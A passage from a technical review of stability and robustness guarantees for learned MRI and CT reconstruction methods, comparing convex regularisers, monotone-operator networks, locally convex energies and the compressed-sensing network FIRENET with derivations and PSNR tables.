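For β up to ½, they prove the same data-fit inequality as for a convex regulariser. The best β on their validation images was always below ½, so the proof covers the denoisers they tested. But mixing loosens the bound on the image. If N had a constant of 0.9 and β were 0.2, the general rule would give K = 0.98 for D, raising the bound from 9 to 49.

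A developer could get K = 0.99 by multiplying the output of any of these denoisers by 0.99. The resulting certificate would be 7.0 for single-coil MRI, but the published experiments do not measure how much this would reduce accuracy.

### Accuracy in MRI and CT

The next table compares the PSNR, in decibels, of methods the two groups tested. The MRI columns are for fastMRI knee images without fat suppression, with simulated undersampling and a noise standard deviation of 0.002. The CT column is for 128 abdominal slices of one patient from a Mayo Clinic dataset, with 200 angles, 400 detector pixels and a noise standard deviation of 1. This gives 80,000 measurements for the 262,144 unknowns (512 × 512 pixels) in each slice. The results for zero-filling (15 coils) and filtered back-projection are identical in the two papers, which makes their other figures comparable.

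| Method | MRI, 1 coil, 4-fold | MRI, 15 coils, 4-fold | MRI, 15 coils, 8-fold | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-filling or filtered back-projection | 27.40 | 27.71 | 23.80 | 27.05 |
| Total variation | 32.44 | 38.06 | 32.77 | 34.11 |
| Plug-and-play, constrained network | 31.37 | 37.88 | 32.52 | 34.11 |
| Plug-and-play, learned splines | not comparable | 38.68 | 32.75 | 35.15 |
| Convex-ridge regulariser | 33.99 | 39.54 | 34.29 | 36.29 |
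| Plug-and-play, DnCNN without guarantee | 35.24 | 39.55 | 35.11 | 36.49 |

The constrained network in the third row has nine layers and 260,225 parameters, yet it does not beat total variation in any column. Limiting each layer separately seems to waste much of the network's capacity. The convex-ridge regulariser has far fewer parameters than this network and beats total variation by 1.5 to 2.2 dB. It also beats a deep convex regulariser that was designed for this CT problem and reached 35.12 dB.

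DnCNN is a widely used denoising network. The tested version constrains the convolutions in its noise estimator but not its batch normalisation, so it has no proof of convergence or stability for these scans. In MRI, it outperforms the convex-ridge regulariser by between 0.01 dB, for 15 coils at four-fold acceleration, and 1.25 dB, for a single coil. In CT with less noise, the convex-ridge regulariser scores higher, at 39.30 dB against 38.93 dB. Goujon and colleagues found that DnCNN tended to oversmooth images and, in rare cases, exaggerated details.

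The convex-ridge results in the table come from regularisers trained on MRI or CT images. Training on photographs instead lowers the results by 0.2 to 0.4 dB, but they remain well above those for total variation. The comparison does not include unrolled networks trained for a particular scanner, which are usually more accurate, so using a convex regulariser may reduce accuracy by more than the table shows.

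Total variation and the three constrained learned methods have only the data-fit inequality as a guarantee. None of the learned methods with PSNR figures here has a known value of L for the image. A fair test of the strong-convexity bound would add (μ/2)‖x‖² to the convex-ridge regulariser and report the PSNR for several values of μ.

### Stability in the null space without strong convexity

*Stability of Data-Dependent Ridge-Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Neumayer and Altekrüger, 2025) proves that a convex-ridge reconstruction is stable even in the null space. The proof assumes that the profiles consist of finitely many quadratic pieces, as the splines above do. On each combination of pieces, the condition for a minimum is a linear equation. Since there are finitely many combinations, a single finite constant κ bounds how fast the solutions change with the data.

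However, the theorem does not give a usable value for κ. In the example with R(x) = ½(x₂ − 100x₁)², the second pixel changes 100 times as fast as the measurement, and κ grows without limit as the coefficient 100 is increased. A regulariser with 32 filters has about 3.3 million filter responses on a 320 × 320 image. If each activation has three segments, there are up to 3 to the power of 3.3 million combinations, so checking them all is impossible.

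The theorem also concerns sets of solutions, guaranteeing that for every solution with data y₁, some solution with data y₂ lies within κ‖y₁ − y₂‖. If the data allow several minimisers, the solver may return one that is further away. Strong convexity avoids this problem because it makes the minimiser unique.

Some regularisers relax convexity to improve accuracy. A weakly convex profile may curve downwards, but only by a limited amount. Such profiles preserve strong edges better because their penalty can grow more slowly as edges get stronger. Denoising remains a convex problem if the weight of R is small enough, but reconstruction may have several local minima when the forward operator has a null space.

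For these regularisers, Neumayer and Altekrüger prove a weaker result about all stationary points, where the gradient is zero. When the data change slightly, every stationary point for the new data is close to one for the original data. The theorem does not specify how small the change must be, and for exceptional data, an original stationary point may have no new one nearby. The theorem therefore gives no certificate for a chosen perturbation budget.

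A data-dependent regulariser keeps the same filters but varies the strength of the penalty across the image. A network computes a mask from the measurements, with a value between a small positive number and 1 for every filter response. A low value reduces the smoothing there, for example along an edge. Neumayer and Altekrüger found that convex and weakly convex profiles denoise about equally well with these masks, and that both do far better than weakly convex profiles without them. Masks can therefore recover much of the accuracy lost by requiring convex profiles.

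The mask makes the proof harder because a measurement error now changes the objective as well as the data. When A has a null space, Neumayer and Altekrüger prove only local stability around a particular scan and solution, and they again do not state how large a change is permitted.

When A is invertible, their bound has two parts. The direct effect of the data is at most 1/σ times the measurement error, where σ is the smallest singular value of A. The effect of the mask is at most 1/σ² times the change in the mask, multiplied by a factor that depends on the filters and profiles. For the two-pixel scanner, 1/σ² is 10,000. A numerical certificate would also need a Lipschitz bound for the network that computes the mask.

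### Convergence and stability

Convergence for fixed data does not imply stability when the data change. For example, gradient descent on ½‖Ax − y‖², with A = diag(1, 0.01), a step size of 1 and a zero starting image, converges, but the image becomes more sensitive to changes in y as it does so. After 8 steps, the Lipschitz constant of the map from y to the image is 1, because the second pixel has barely responded to its measurement. The constant rises to 63 after 10,000 steps and tends to 100 in the limit.

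A certificate for the limit also does not automatically cover the image the program returns when it stops. If the objective is μ-strongly convex and its gradient has norm g at the final image, that image is within g/μ of the exact minimiser. With μ = 0.01 and g = 0.001, the distance is at most 0.1, so the difference between two returned images can exceed the certified bound by up to 0.2. For plug-and-play, a final step of norm s leaves the image within sK/(1 − K) of the limit. At K = 0.99 and s = 0.001, this distance is also about 0.1.

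If R is merely convex, a small gradient gives no such limit on the distance to a minimiser. The developer cannot tell from the gradient alone how much the null-space part of the image may still change if the solver runs longer.

### A Lipschitz-constrained network for sparse-view CT

*Prompting Lipschitz-constrained network for multiple-in-one sparse-view CT reconstruction* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines an unrolled reconstruction with a prior network called LipNet. Each stage takes a gradient step towards the data and then applies LipNet. Inside LipNet, learned filters W transform the image, a thresholding step shrinks the responses and sets small ones to zero, and Wᵀ transforms the result back. A second network computes the thresholds from the image and a mask of the angles the scanner measured, so one trained model can handle 60, 90, 120 or 180 angles.

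On 500 test images from Mayo Clinic data, the model reached 36.95 dB with 60 angles, compared with 36.20 dB for the best competing network, even though the competitors were trained separately for each number of angles. With 180 angles it reached 41.91 dB, slightly below three competitors, the best of which reached 42.03 dB. The comparison includes filtered back-projection but not total variation.

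The robustness claim is much weaker than the name suggests. The theorem on Lipschitz continuity states that some number v > 0 exists for which

‖D(x₁) − D(x₂)‖² ≤ v‖x₁ − x₂‖²

for all images x₁ and x₂, where D is LipNet. It does not state a value for v or a way to compute one, so it cannot give a certificate.

Shi and colleagues base this theorem on an earlier one that limits how far LipNet's output can be from its input. That limit alone is not enough, so a proof must also use other properties of the architecture. For example, a function that adds 0.1 to non-negative numbers and subtracts 0.1 from negative ones changes every number by only 0.1, but its output jumps by 0.2 at zero.

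A further theorem shows that the iteration converges under certain conditions on v and the smallest and largest eigenvalues of AᵀA. In the Mayo experiments, the scanner takes at most 144,000 measurements of an image with 262,144 pixels, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero. The theorem then requires v < 1, but knowing that some positive v exists does not establish this. Even if v were below 1, the theorem would only show that the iteration converges for fixed data.

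LipNet's Lipschitz constant would be at most 1 if its thresholds were fixed and ‖W‖ were at most 1, because each internal step, with the published settings, adds 0.1 times the original input to 0.9 times the filtered result. Multiplying the network's output by 0.99 would then give K = 0.99. This calculation does not apply to the published network, which computes its thresholds from the image and drops the usual requirement that WᵀW equal the identity.

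## Monotone networks run to a fixed point

The proof of the strong-convexity bound uses only one property of ∇R, which is that ⟨∇R(x₁) − ∇R(x₂), d⟩ is at least μ‖d‖². Maps that are not the gradient of any function can also have this property, so the proof still holds if ∇R is replaced with a network F that has it. Pramanik, Zimmerman and Jacob do this for MRI in *Memory-efficient model-based deep learning with convergence and robustness guarantees*, and call the method monotone operator learning (MOL).

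A map F is m-monotone, for a number m > 0, if

Re⟨F(x₁) − F(x₂), x₁ − x₂⟩ ≥ m‖x₁ − x₂‖²

for all images x₁ and x₂. MRI images are complex, so the definition takes the real part. For a function of one real variable, it means a slope of at least m everywhere. In two dimensions, F(a, b) = (0.1a − b, a + 0.1b) is 0.1-monotone because the two products of a and b cancel in the inner product. This F circulates around the origin, so it is not the gradient of any function.

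### A monotone network and its stability bound

MOL builds F from a denoiser H by setting F = I − H, so F estimates the noise in an image. If H has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 − m, then for d = x₁ − x₂

Re⟨F(x₁) − F(x₂), d⟩ = ‖d‖² − Re⟨H(x₁) − H(x₂), d⟩ ≥ ‖d‖² − (1 − m)‖d‖² = m‖d‖²

and F is m-monotone. The triangle inequality also shows that F has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 − m.

The reconstruction is the image x that solves

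λAᴴ(Ax − y) + F(x) = 0

Here λ multiplies the data term, so a large λ gives the measurements more weight. To find x, the program repeats one step until the image stops changing. A network whose output is the fixed point of a repeated step is called a deep equilibrium model.

Let d now be the change in the solution when the measurements change by e. The steps of the strong-convexity proof give

λ‖Ad‖² + m‖d‖² ≤ λ Re⟨Aᴴe, d⟩ ≤ λ‖Aᴴe‖ · ‖d‖

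and therefore

‖d‖ ≤ (λ/m)‖Aᴴe‖

The bound holds for every linear A, even one with a large null space. When e = 0, it also implies that at most one image solves the equation.

The constant λ/m multiplies the perturbation after Aᴴ has mapped it to image space. This helps when there are many coils, because Aᴴ removes the part of the noise that corresponds to no image. Suppose the running example had 15 coils, with sensitivity maps whose squared magnitudes sum to 1 at every pixel. Thermal noise would then have a norm of about 8.8 in the data but only about 2.3 after Aᴴ. With a single coil, Aᴴ leaves the norm unchanged.

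Pramanik, Zimmerman and Jacob limit H to 0.9, so m = 0.1 and the bound is 10λ. Training adjusts λ, but they do not report its final value, so the published network has no numerical certificate. Their program computes its starting image with a weight of 100. If the trained λ were also 100, the bound would be 1,000.

Keeping the term λ‖Ad‖², as in the strong-convexity proof, gives a second bound:

‖d‖ ≤ ½√(λ/m) ‖e‖

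For m = 0.1, this constant is 1.6 at λ = 1 and 16 at λ = 100. At λ = 1, a structured error of norm 0.18 could change the image by up to 1.8 according to the bound λ/m, but by no more than 0.28 according to the square-root bound. The 5 × 5 lesion has a norm of 0.5, so only the square-root bound rules out a change as large as the lesion.

### How fast the iteration must converge

The MOL iteration is

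xₙ₊₁ = (I + αλAᴴA)⁻¹ ((1 − α)xₙ + αH(xₙ) + αλAᴴy)

where α is a step size. At α = 1 this is the MoDL iteration, with the weight on the data term instead of the denoiser term. The inverse matrix never enlarges a difference, but it leaves null-space differences unchanged, so the rest of the step must shrink them. The expression (1 − α)x + αH(x) equals x − αF(x). Expanding the square gives

‖d − α(F(x₁) − F(x₂))‖² ≤ (1 − 2αm + α²(2 − m)²)‖d‖²

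The guaranteed contraction factor per iteration is below 1 if the step size α is less than 2m/(2 − m)², which is 0.0554 for m = 0.1. The published experiments use α = 0.055, just under the limit, where the terms −2αm and α²(2 − m)² almost cancel. The factor is then 0.99996, which guarantees a 10,000-fold reduction in error only after about 230,000 iterations. Halving the step size to 0.0277 reduces this number to about 6,600.

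The published stability bound also depends on the step size α and gives about 1,380λ at α = 0.055. However, the solution of the equation does not depend on α, so 10λ holds for any step size at which the iteration converges.

The convergence formula is conservative because it uses only the monotonicity of F and its Lipschitz constant. A general monotone map may need a small step; with the circulating map above, a step with α = 1 enlarges null-space differences by a factor of 1.35. But MOL's F has the form I − H, and applying the triangle inequality to (1 − α)x + αH(x) gives a factor of at most (1 − α) + α(1 − m) = 1 − αm for every α up to 1. The table compares the two calculations for m = 0.1.

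| Step size α | Factor from monotonicity | Iterations for 10,000-fold reduction | Factor from H directly | Iterations for 10,000-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0277 | 0.9986 | 6,600 | 0.9972 | 3,300 |
| 0.055 | 0.99996 | 230,000 | 0.9945 | 1,700 |
| 1 | no guarantee | none | 0.9 | 88 |

In the experiments, the program stopped after about 28 iterations, when the relative change in the image fell below 0.0001. At α = 0.055, both calculations guarantee convergence only after far more iterations. One likely reason for the difference is that the scans had 12 or 15 coils at four-fold acceleration, so the data constrain many directions that a single coil would leave free. The inverse matrix shrinks errors in a direction with singular value σ by an extra factor of 1/(1 + αλσ²).

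In the null space, each iteration keeps 94.5% of the current image and takes 5.5% from the denoiser's output. After 28 iterations, the starting image still has a direct weight of 0.945²⁸, or about 20%. The stopping bound for plug-and-play, with K = 0.9945, guarantees only that the remaining distance to the fixed point is at most 1.8% of the image norm. In the running example, that bound is 1.7, more than three times the norm of the lesion.

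A developer can avoid this gap by running the same number of iterations on every scan. The same recursion then shows that two returned images differ by at most the larger of ‖d₀‖ and (λ/m)‖Aᴴe‖, where d₀ is the difference between their starting images. This bound holds even if the iteration has not converged, but it assumes that the program applies the inverse matrix exactly.

### Enforcing the limit or estimating it

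The guarantees depend on H having a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 − m. The MOL-SN version enforces this by spectral normalisation. H has five convolutional layers, and the training program limits the norm of each to the fifth root of 0.9, about 0.979, so that their product is at most 0.9.

The bound is sensitive to small errors in these norms. If power iteration underestimates every norm by 1%, the constant of H could be 0.946, which reduces m to 0.054 and raises the bound from 10λ to 18.5λ.

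The version called MOL-LR estimates the constant instead. For each training image, it uses gradient ascent to search for the perturbation that H enlarges most, and a penalty in the training loss grows without limit as the estimate approaches 0.9. The search can underestimate the true constant, so MOL-LR has no strict guarantee. As printed, the formula also limits the square of the estimate to 0.9. The constant could then reach 0.949 even if the search were perfect, which would almost double the bound.

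Pramanik, Zimmerman and Jacob compared the two versions at four-fold acceleration. They trained on 45 subjects from the Calgary-Campinas brain dataset and tested on 20. For the fastMRI knee data, they trained on 50 subjects and tested on 20. The conventional baseline was SENSE, a least-squares reconstruction that uses the coil sensitivities.

| Method | Limit on the network | Knee PSNR (dB) | Brain PSNR (dB) | Seconds per knee slice |
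|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENSE | no network | 33.04 | 31.13 | 0.07 |
| U-Net | none | 35.12 | 34.69 | 0.08 |
| MOL-SN | enforced | 34.86 | 33.05 | 0.32 |
| MOL-LR | estimated | 38.34 | 36.56 | 0.47 |
| MoDL, 10 iterations | none | 38.74 | 36.89 | 0.19 |
| MoDL-LR, 10 iterations | estimated | 36.53 | 34.63 | 0.19 |

Enforcing the limit lowers PSNR by almost 4 dB compared with MoDL, and MOL-SN scores below even the U-Net. On the knee scans, MOL-LR is only 0.40 dB below MoDL (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.64 dB). *IMPROVED MODEL BASED DEEP LEARNING USING MONOTONE OPERATOR LEARNING (MOL)* (Pramanik and Jacob, 2021) reported the same pattern earlier on brain scans from nine subjects. At four-fold acceleration, MoDL reached 41.02 dB, MOL-LR 40.75 dB and MOL-SN 38.31 dB.

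Part of the loss may come from how MOL-SN enforces its limit. Its denoiser had an estimated Lipschitz constant of about 0.7, although the proof allows 0.9. Applying spectral normalisation to each layer separately also rules out skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Designing stable neural networks using convex analysis and ODEs* describes networks that have these connections and a Lipschitz constant of provably at most 1, provided the norms of their linear operators are controlled. Multiplying the output of such a network by 0.9 would satisfy MOL's condition, but this does not show how accurate the reconstruction would be.

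To attack the networks, Pramanik, Zimmerman and Jacob searched for the measurement perturbation that changed the output most. On the brain scans, a perturbation with 15% of the data norm lowered the PSNR of MoDL and the U-Net by about 10 dB. MOL-LR and MOL-SN lost about 4 to 5 dB with Gaussian noise of that norm, and about as much under the attack. MoDL's PSNR began to fall steeply only when the perturbation exceeded about 10% of the data norm, roughly four times the relative thermal noise in the running example. The tests therefore show a clear advantage for MOL mainly for perturbations well above that noise.

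One experiment suggests that the estimated limit can fail. With α = 1, MOL-LR's iteration count rose rapidly after about 100 rounds of training, and the method did not converge. The published explanation is that α = 1 violates the step-size condition. However, by the triangle inequality, the iteration at α = 1 would converge for every scan if H had a constant of 0.9, or even 0.949. Unless an inexact data-consistency step caused the problem, H must have enlarged some differences by more than the search detected. This does not prove that the final MOL-LR network, which came from a different run, violates its limit, but both runs used the same kind of estimate.

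### Training with less memory

An unrolled network must store the intermediate results of all its iterations for training. A deep equilibrium model can compute the training gradient from the fixed-point equation alone, by solving a second fixed-point problem. It stores only one iteration, so MOL uses about a tenth of the memory of a ten-iteration MoDL network. But reconstruction takes about 2.5 times as long because MOL runs more iterations.

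The memory saving allowed Pramanik, Zimmerman and Jacob to reconstruct 20 to 25 frames of a beating heart together. On eight test subjects at four-fold acceleration, MOL-LR reached 40.68 dB, compared with 38.21 dB for a MoDL network that processed each frame separately. The gain comes from using neighbouring frames, so it is evidence for the value of the memory saving, not the monotone constraint.

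If the iterations do not converge, the computed training gradient is wrong. An unconstrained version of MOL diverged after about ten rounds of training. The limit on H therefore also keeps training stable, even when no certificate is needed.

### Sharing the constraint with the data term

John, Chand and Jacob (2023), in *Local monotone operator learning using non-monotone operators*, relax MOL in two ways. Their method, MnM-MOL, does not require F itself to be monotone. It requires this only of the sum

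Q(x) = AᴴAx + F(x)/λ

The data term can then compensate for directions in which F is not monotone. For example, if A has full rank, F(x) = βx − λAᴴAx may not be monotone, but Q(x) = (β/λ)x is monotone for any β > 0. This contradicts the original claim that a unique solution always requires a monotone F.

The extra freedom does not extend to the null space of A. If Az = 0, the data term adds nothing to Q(x + z) − Q(x), so F alone must satisfy the monotone inequality in the direction z. In single-coil MRI at four-fold acceleration, this applies to the unsampled three quarters of k-space.

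The other relaxation requires Q to be monotone only within a ball of radius δ around each training reconstruction. During training, gradient ascent searches for the two images in the ball with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance under the map I − Q. The loss includes a penalty if this ratio exceeds 1 − m. As with MOL-LR, the search can miss the worst pair.

The next table gives the PSNR in decibels for 20 brain and 10 knee test subjects. MOL-L applies the local constraint only to F.

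| Method | Brain, 4-fold | Brain, 6-fold | Knee, 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENSE | 30.59 | 30.01 | 33.77 |
| MOL-SN | 32.31 | 31.57 | 34.54 |
| MOL-L | 33.84 | 33.04 | 36.38 |
| MnM-MOL | 34.71 | 33.80 | 37.65 |
| MoDL | 34.98 | 34.09 | 37.67 |

MnM-MOL almost matches MoDL. Sharing the constraint with the data term accounts for 0.8 to 1.3 dB of MnM-MOL's advantage over MOL-SN. The remaining 1.5 to 1.8 dB could come from making the constraint local, from estimating the constant instead of enforcing it, or from both, because MOL-L differs from MOL-SN in both ways.

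### A convex energy near the training images

Chand and Jacob (2025), in *MAP Image Recovery with Guarantees using Locally Convex Multi-Scale Energy (LC-MUSE) Model*, apply the local constraint to a learned regulariser. Its value, or energy, is

E(x) = ‖x − Ψ(x)‖² / (2s²)

where Ψ is a five-layer network and s is a noise level used in training. The energy is low for images that Ψ leaves almost unchanged. Training teaches the gradient of E to estimate noise added to clean images, and a penalty encourages this gradient to be m-monotone near each training image. E is then strongly convex there, although it may have several minima elsewhere.

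Like plug-and-play methods and unlike MOL, LC-MUSE learns its prior without a model of the scanner's measurements. On fastMRI brain scans from 50 test subjects, it was compared with an input-convex network, whose energy is convex everywhere by construction.

| Method | 2-fold, PSNR (dB) | 6-fold, PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| SENSE | 34.29 | 35.08 |
| Input-convex network | 36.49 | 35.97 |
| LC-MUSE | 38.34 | 36.98 |
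| Same type of energy, no convexity penalty | 38.39 | 36.61 |
| MOL with estimated limit | 37.80 | 36.91 |

The two accelerations use different kinds of sampling pattern, which may explain why SENSE does better at six-fold acceleration. The locally convex energy performs almost as well as the unconstrained one and gains 1.0 to 1.9 dB over the globally convex one. Chand and Jacob report no attacks on LC-MUSE, so its robustness depends entirely on the theorem and on a constraint that training encourages but does not enforce.

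The theorem bounds the change in the image by ‖e‖/(mη²), where η is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. Since 1/η² is the weight of the data term, this is the same bound as MOL's λ/m. With η = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the constant 1/(mη²) is 100,000. The reconstruction program rescales the data term by replacing η with η/s, which would lower the constant to 10 if the scanner's noise equalled the training noise level s.

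### Checking the local region for a new scan

A local guarantee covers only part of the space of images, and a hospital would need to know whether a new patient's scan belongs to it. For MnM-MOL, let x* be the fixed point for the new data. The stability proof requires three conditions:

1. The starting image is within δ of x*.
2. I − Q enlarges no difference by more than a factor of 1 − m anywhere within δ of x*.
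3. The perturbation satisfies ‖Aᴴe‖ ≤ mδ.

If they hold, the image changes by at most ‖Aᴴe‖/m.

To meet the starting condition, John and colleagues begin from the SENSE image and set δ to the largest relative error of SENSE on the training scans. A new scan may have a larger SENSE error, but if the iteration converges, a program can test for this by measuring the distance between the SENSE image and the final reconstruction.

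The perturbation condition is restrictive. In the running example, a SENSE image with a PSNR of 30.6 dB, the average for the brain scans at four-fold acceleration, would differ from the true image by a norm of about 9.5, or 10% of the image norm. If δ had this value and m were 0.1, the proof would cover perturbations up to a norm of 0.95. This includes the structured-error budget of 0.18, but not thermal noise with a norm of 2.26 or attacks of the sizes that John and colleagues tested, 5% and 10% of the data norm. MnM-MOL resisted those attacks better than MoDL, but that result is empirical. Even for an error of 0.18, the bound allows a change of 1.8, enough to hide the lesion.

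No practical test exists for the condition on I − Q. A search around x* can disprove it but cannot prove it. A proof would need an upper bound over every image within 10% of the reconstruction, and that region is too large for available methods to give tight bounds. *Diffusion at Absolute Zero* (2025), which uses a learned energy for MRI, similarly notes that convexity outside a ball is difficult to verify for deep models.

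Training does not settle the question either. The penalty acts near the reconstructions of a few dozen training subjects, and a new patient's image probably lies further than δ from all of them. John and colleagues assume that the training images are dense enough for the balls to form a continuous tube around all realistic images. This assumption is least plausible for a rare disease absent from the training set. LC-MUSE has the same problem because it also chooses δ from the SENSE errors of its training images and estimates the constant by gradient ascent.

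Both local theorems also allow other solutions outside the ball. If a perturbation moves the SENSE image far enough, the program may converge to one of them, and the proof does not limit how different the resulting image could be.

### Equilibrium models without a monotone constraint

Recent equilibrium models often give up a unique fixed point to gain accuracy. In *i-DEQ*, Clerc, Renaud and colleagues (2026) train an energy of the same general form as LC-MUSE but without a convexity penalty, and add momentum to speed up the iteration. They prove that the gradient of the objective tends to zero. The limit can be any critical point, and several may exist, so the theorem doesn't bound how far a measurement error can move the image.

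The i-DEQ experiments used 100 single-coil fastMRI knee images for training and 20 for testing at eight-fold acceleration. i-DEQ reached 28.21 dB and took 70 seconds per image. An earlier equilibrium model, ELDER, reached 28.20 dB in 319 seconds, and MoDL reached 27.52 dB in 0.6 seconds. The unrolled networks showed signs of overfitting to the small training set, so the accuracy comparison may not hold with more data. With 100 iterations per training step, a conventional equilibrium model became unstable, while i-DEQ remained stable. But when trained to fill in missing pixels in noisy photographs, the basic version of i-DEQ also eventually diverged.

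## Networks built from compressed-sensing algorithms

The bounds for convex and monotone methods limit only the change in the output. For nearly sparse images, compressed sensing also bounds the error relative to the true image. *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) turns a compressed-sensing solver into a network called FIRENET (fast iterative restarted network) and proves such an error bound for it. The paper also proves that, for certain other problems, an accurate network exists but no algorithm can compute it.

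### Sparsity in levels and the robust null space property

A wavelet transform W describes an image by coefficients that each measure a change in brightness at one position and scale. Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, compare the average brightness of neighbouring blocks, and their transform preserves Euclidean length. Most fine-scale coefficients of a medical image are close to zero because few positions contain a sharp edge, but many coarse-scale coefficients are large.

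Sparsity in levels limits the number of non-zero coefficients separately at each scale, with at most s₁ at the coarsest scale, s₂ at the next, and so on. A single limit on the total would also allow images whose non-zero coefficients are all at the finest scale. A scanner that measures mainly low frequencies could not recover those images.

Real images are only approximately sparse. With a single sparsity limit s, the distance of an image x from being sparse is σₛ(Wx), the sum of the absolute values of all its coefficients except the s largest.

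Sparsity is useful only if the null space contains no sparse image changes. The robust null space property is a quantitative version of this condition. It holds with constants ρ < 1 and γ > 0 if

‖(Wv)_S‖ ≤ (ρ/√s) ‖(Wv)_R‖₁ + γ‖Av‖

for every image change v and every set S of at most s coefficients. R contains the remaining coefficients, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If Av = 0, the last term vanishes, and the inequality prevents v from being concentrated in s coefficients.

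An example is a three-pixel image with the pixel values as coefficients and s = 1. If the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), each entry is half the sum of the other two, so null-space changes satisfy the inequality with ρ = ½. If the null space instead consists of the multiples of (1, 0.1, 0.1), the inequality fails. The sparse image (1, 0, 0) then has the same data as (0, −0.1, −0.1). Minimising the sum of absolute values gives the second image, because its sum is 0.2 and the sparse image's is 1.

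For sparsity in levels, S may contain at most sₗ coefficients at level l. In the sum over R, coefficients at that level have a weight such as √(s/sₗ), where s is the total of the limits, so the weights are larger at levels where fewer coefficients should be non-zero.

### The recovery bound

Neyra-Nesterenko and Adcock (2022), in *NESTANets*, use the version with a single limit and state its constants explicitly. If the property holds, any two images x and z satisfy

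‖z − x‖ ≤ (c₁/√s) (‖Wz‖₁ − ‖Wx‖₁ + 2σₛ(Wx)) + c₂‖A(z − x)‖

with c₁ = (1 + ρ)²/(1 − ρ) and c₂ = (3 + ρ)γ/(1 − ρ).

Let x be the true image, and let z minimise ‖Wz‖₁ among all images that agree with the data to within the noise budget η. The true image also agrees with the data to within η, so ‖Wz‖₁ cannot exceed ‖Wx‖₁. The data of the two images differ by at most 2η. Therefore

‖z − x‖ ≤ C₁σₛ(Wx)/√s + C₂η

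with C₁ = 2c₁ and C₂ = 2c₂. For ρ = ½ and γ = √2, C₁ is 9 and C₂ is 19.8.

The same inequality shows why sparse images avoid the kernel-based limits. If x and z are both s-sparse, it reduces to ‖x − z‖ ≤ c₂‖A(x − z)‖. With c₂ = 9.9, no two s-sparse images can differ by a detail like the artificial tumour of Gottschling and colleagues, whose norm is more than 70 times that of its measurements.

The recovery bound also indirectly limits how much the output can change. Two noisy scans of the same patient give images that are both within C₁σₛ(Wx)/√s + C₂η of the truth, so the images differ by at most twice that amount. This limit does not shrink to zero as the two scans become more alike, so it is not a Lipschitz bound. Colbrook and colleagues call the noise constant C₂ an asymptotic local Lipschitz constant, which fits perturbations of the noise-free data of an exactly sparse image but fits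 scans of real patients less well.

### How FIRENET computes an image

FIRENET works with the wavelet coefficients c of the image. Let B be the map from these coefficients to the measurements, that is, the inverse wavelet transform followed by the forward operator. The network approximately minimises

λ Σ wᵢ|cᵢ| + ‖Bc − y‖

where the wᵢ are the weights for the different levels. The second term is not squared, unlike in the usual objective.

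The solver is the primal-dual iteration. It uses the fact that ‖Bc − y‖ is the largest inner product of Bc − y with any vector u of length at most 1. The iteration improves c and u in turn, and one round of its standard form is

cₙ₊₁ = shrink(cₙ − τBᴴuₙ)

uₙ₊₁ = clip(uₙ + θ(B(2cₙ₊₁ − cₙ) − y))

"Shrink" moves each coefficient towards zero by τλwᵢ, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is smaller than that. "Clip" rescales u to length 1 if u is longer than that. Like a network layer, each line applies a fixed matrix, adds an offset that depends on y, and then applies a simple nonlinear function.

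No part of FIRENET is learned. The scanner and the wavelet transform determine B, and the user supplies the sparsity limits, the weights, ρ, γ, an error level and bounds on the sizes of the image and the data. FIRENET is an unrolled network in which every step keeps its original mathematical form, and it could equally be called a compressed-sensing solver with a fixed running time.

### Restarts

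*On the existence of stable and accurate neural networks for image reconstruction*, by Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, describes a forerunner of FIRENET that runs without restarts. Its error bound falls only in proportion to 1/n after n iterations. For a 512 × 512 image of norm 1, with a quarter of each frequency band sampled, the term that depends on n is about 890/n, up to a constant of order 1. The bound is therefore uninformative for the first several hundred iterations, and guaranteeing each further correct digit takes ten times as many layers.

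FIRENET instead stops after p rounds and starts again from the result, with new step sizes. Suppose a run starts at distance d from the true coefficients. With step sizes matched to d, the averaged result of p rounds has an objective that exceeds the value at the true coefficients by at most about ‖B‖d/p. The null space property turns this excess into a distance:

new distance ≤ C(‖B‖d/p + δ)

Here C depends on ρ and γ, and δ combines the noise with how far the image is from being sparse. If p is about eC‖B‖, where e ≈ 2.718, the first term is about d/e, so each run divides the distance by about e and adds Cδ.

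For example, with an initial distance of 1 and Cδ = 0.01, the bounds after successive runs are 0.378, 0.149, 0.065, 0.034 and 0.022. They approach 0.016, where the reduction in each run equals the added error. Without the null space property, a small objective would not imply a small distance, so restarting would not have this effect.

The FIRENET theorem bounds the error by a constant times δ + e⁻ⁿ for a network whose depth is proportional to n. The full version also covers rounding errors in the nonlinear steps and shows that they accumulate slowly.

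### Tests against trained networks

Colbrook and colleagues compared FIRENET with AUTOMAP, a trained network that maps MRI measurements directly to an image. For each network, they searched separately for three increasingly large perturbations of a brain scan with 60% subsampling, and they made each FIRENET perturbation at least as large as its AUTOMAP counterpart. The attack completely deformed AUTOMAP's image. FIRENET's error was at most of the same order as the perturbation, although the researchers spent much more effort tuning the attack against FIRENET. The condition number of AAᴴ was 1, so the singular values of the measurement matrix A cannot explain AUTOMAP's failure.

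A second experiment tested both stability and accuracy. Two U-Nets learned to reconstruct 1024 × 1024 images of ellipses from 15% of the Fourier samples, one from noise-free data and the other from data with random noise of varying strength. The test image included a line of small text, which the training images lacked.

| Network | Under attack | Small text |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained without noise | unstable | visible |
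| U-Net trained with noise | stable | almost erased |
| FIRENET | stable | visible |

In another example, which used 12% of the samples, a U-Net trained on ellipses produced a false dark area inside a white ellipse from noise-free data. The area faded when random noise was added. FIRENET's reconstructions had no such area with or without noise. Testing with added noise could therefore miss a hallucination that occurs on clean data.

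These results come from a few images, and the ellipses and letters have sharp edges that suit wavelets. A faint lesion with soft edges would be a harder test of accuracy. Neyra-Nesterenko and Adcock also note that sparsity-based methods were quite susceptible to attacks in some studies.

Colbrook and colleagues also placed a 25-layer FIRENET after AUTOMAP and used AUTOMAP's image as its starting point. FIRENET repaired the damaged image, and the combination resisted a new attack. But if the theory's conditions hold, at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the starting error remains after five restarts. In that case, the combination gains stability but loses most of what AUTOMAP contributed, including any correct detail that sparsity alone cannot recover.

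### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

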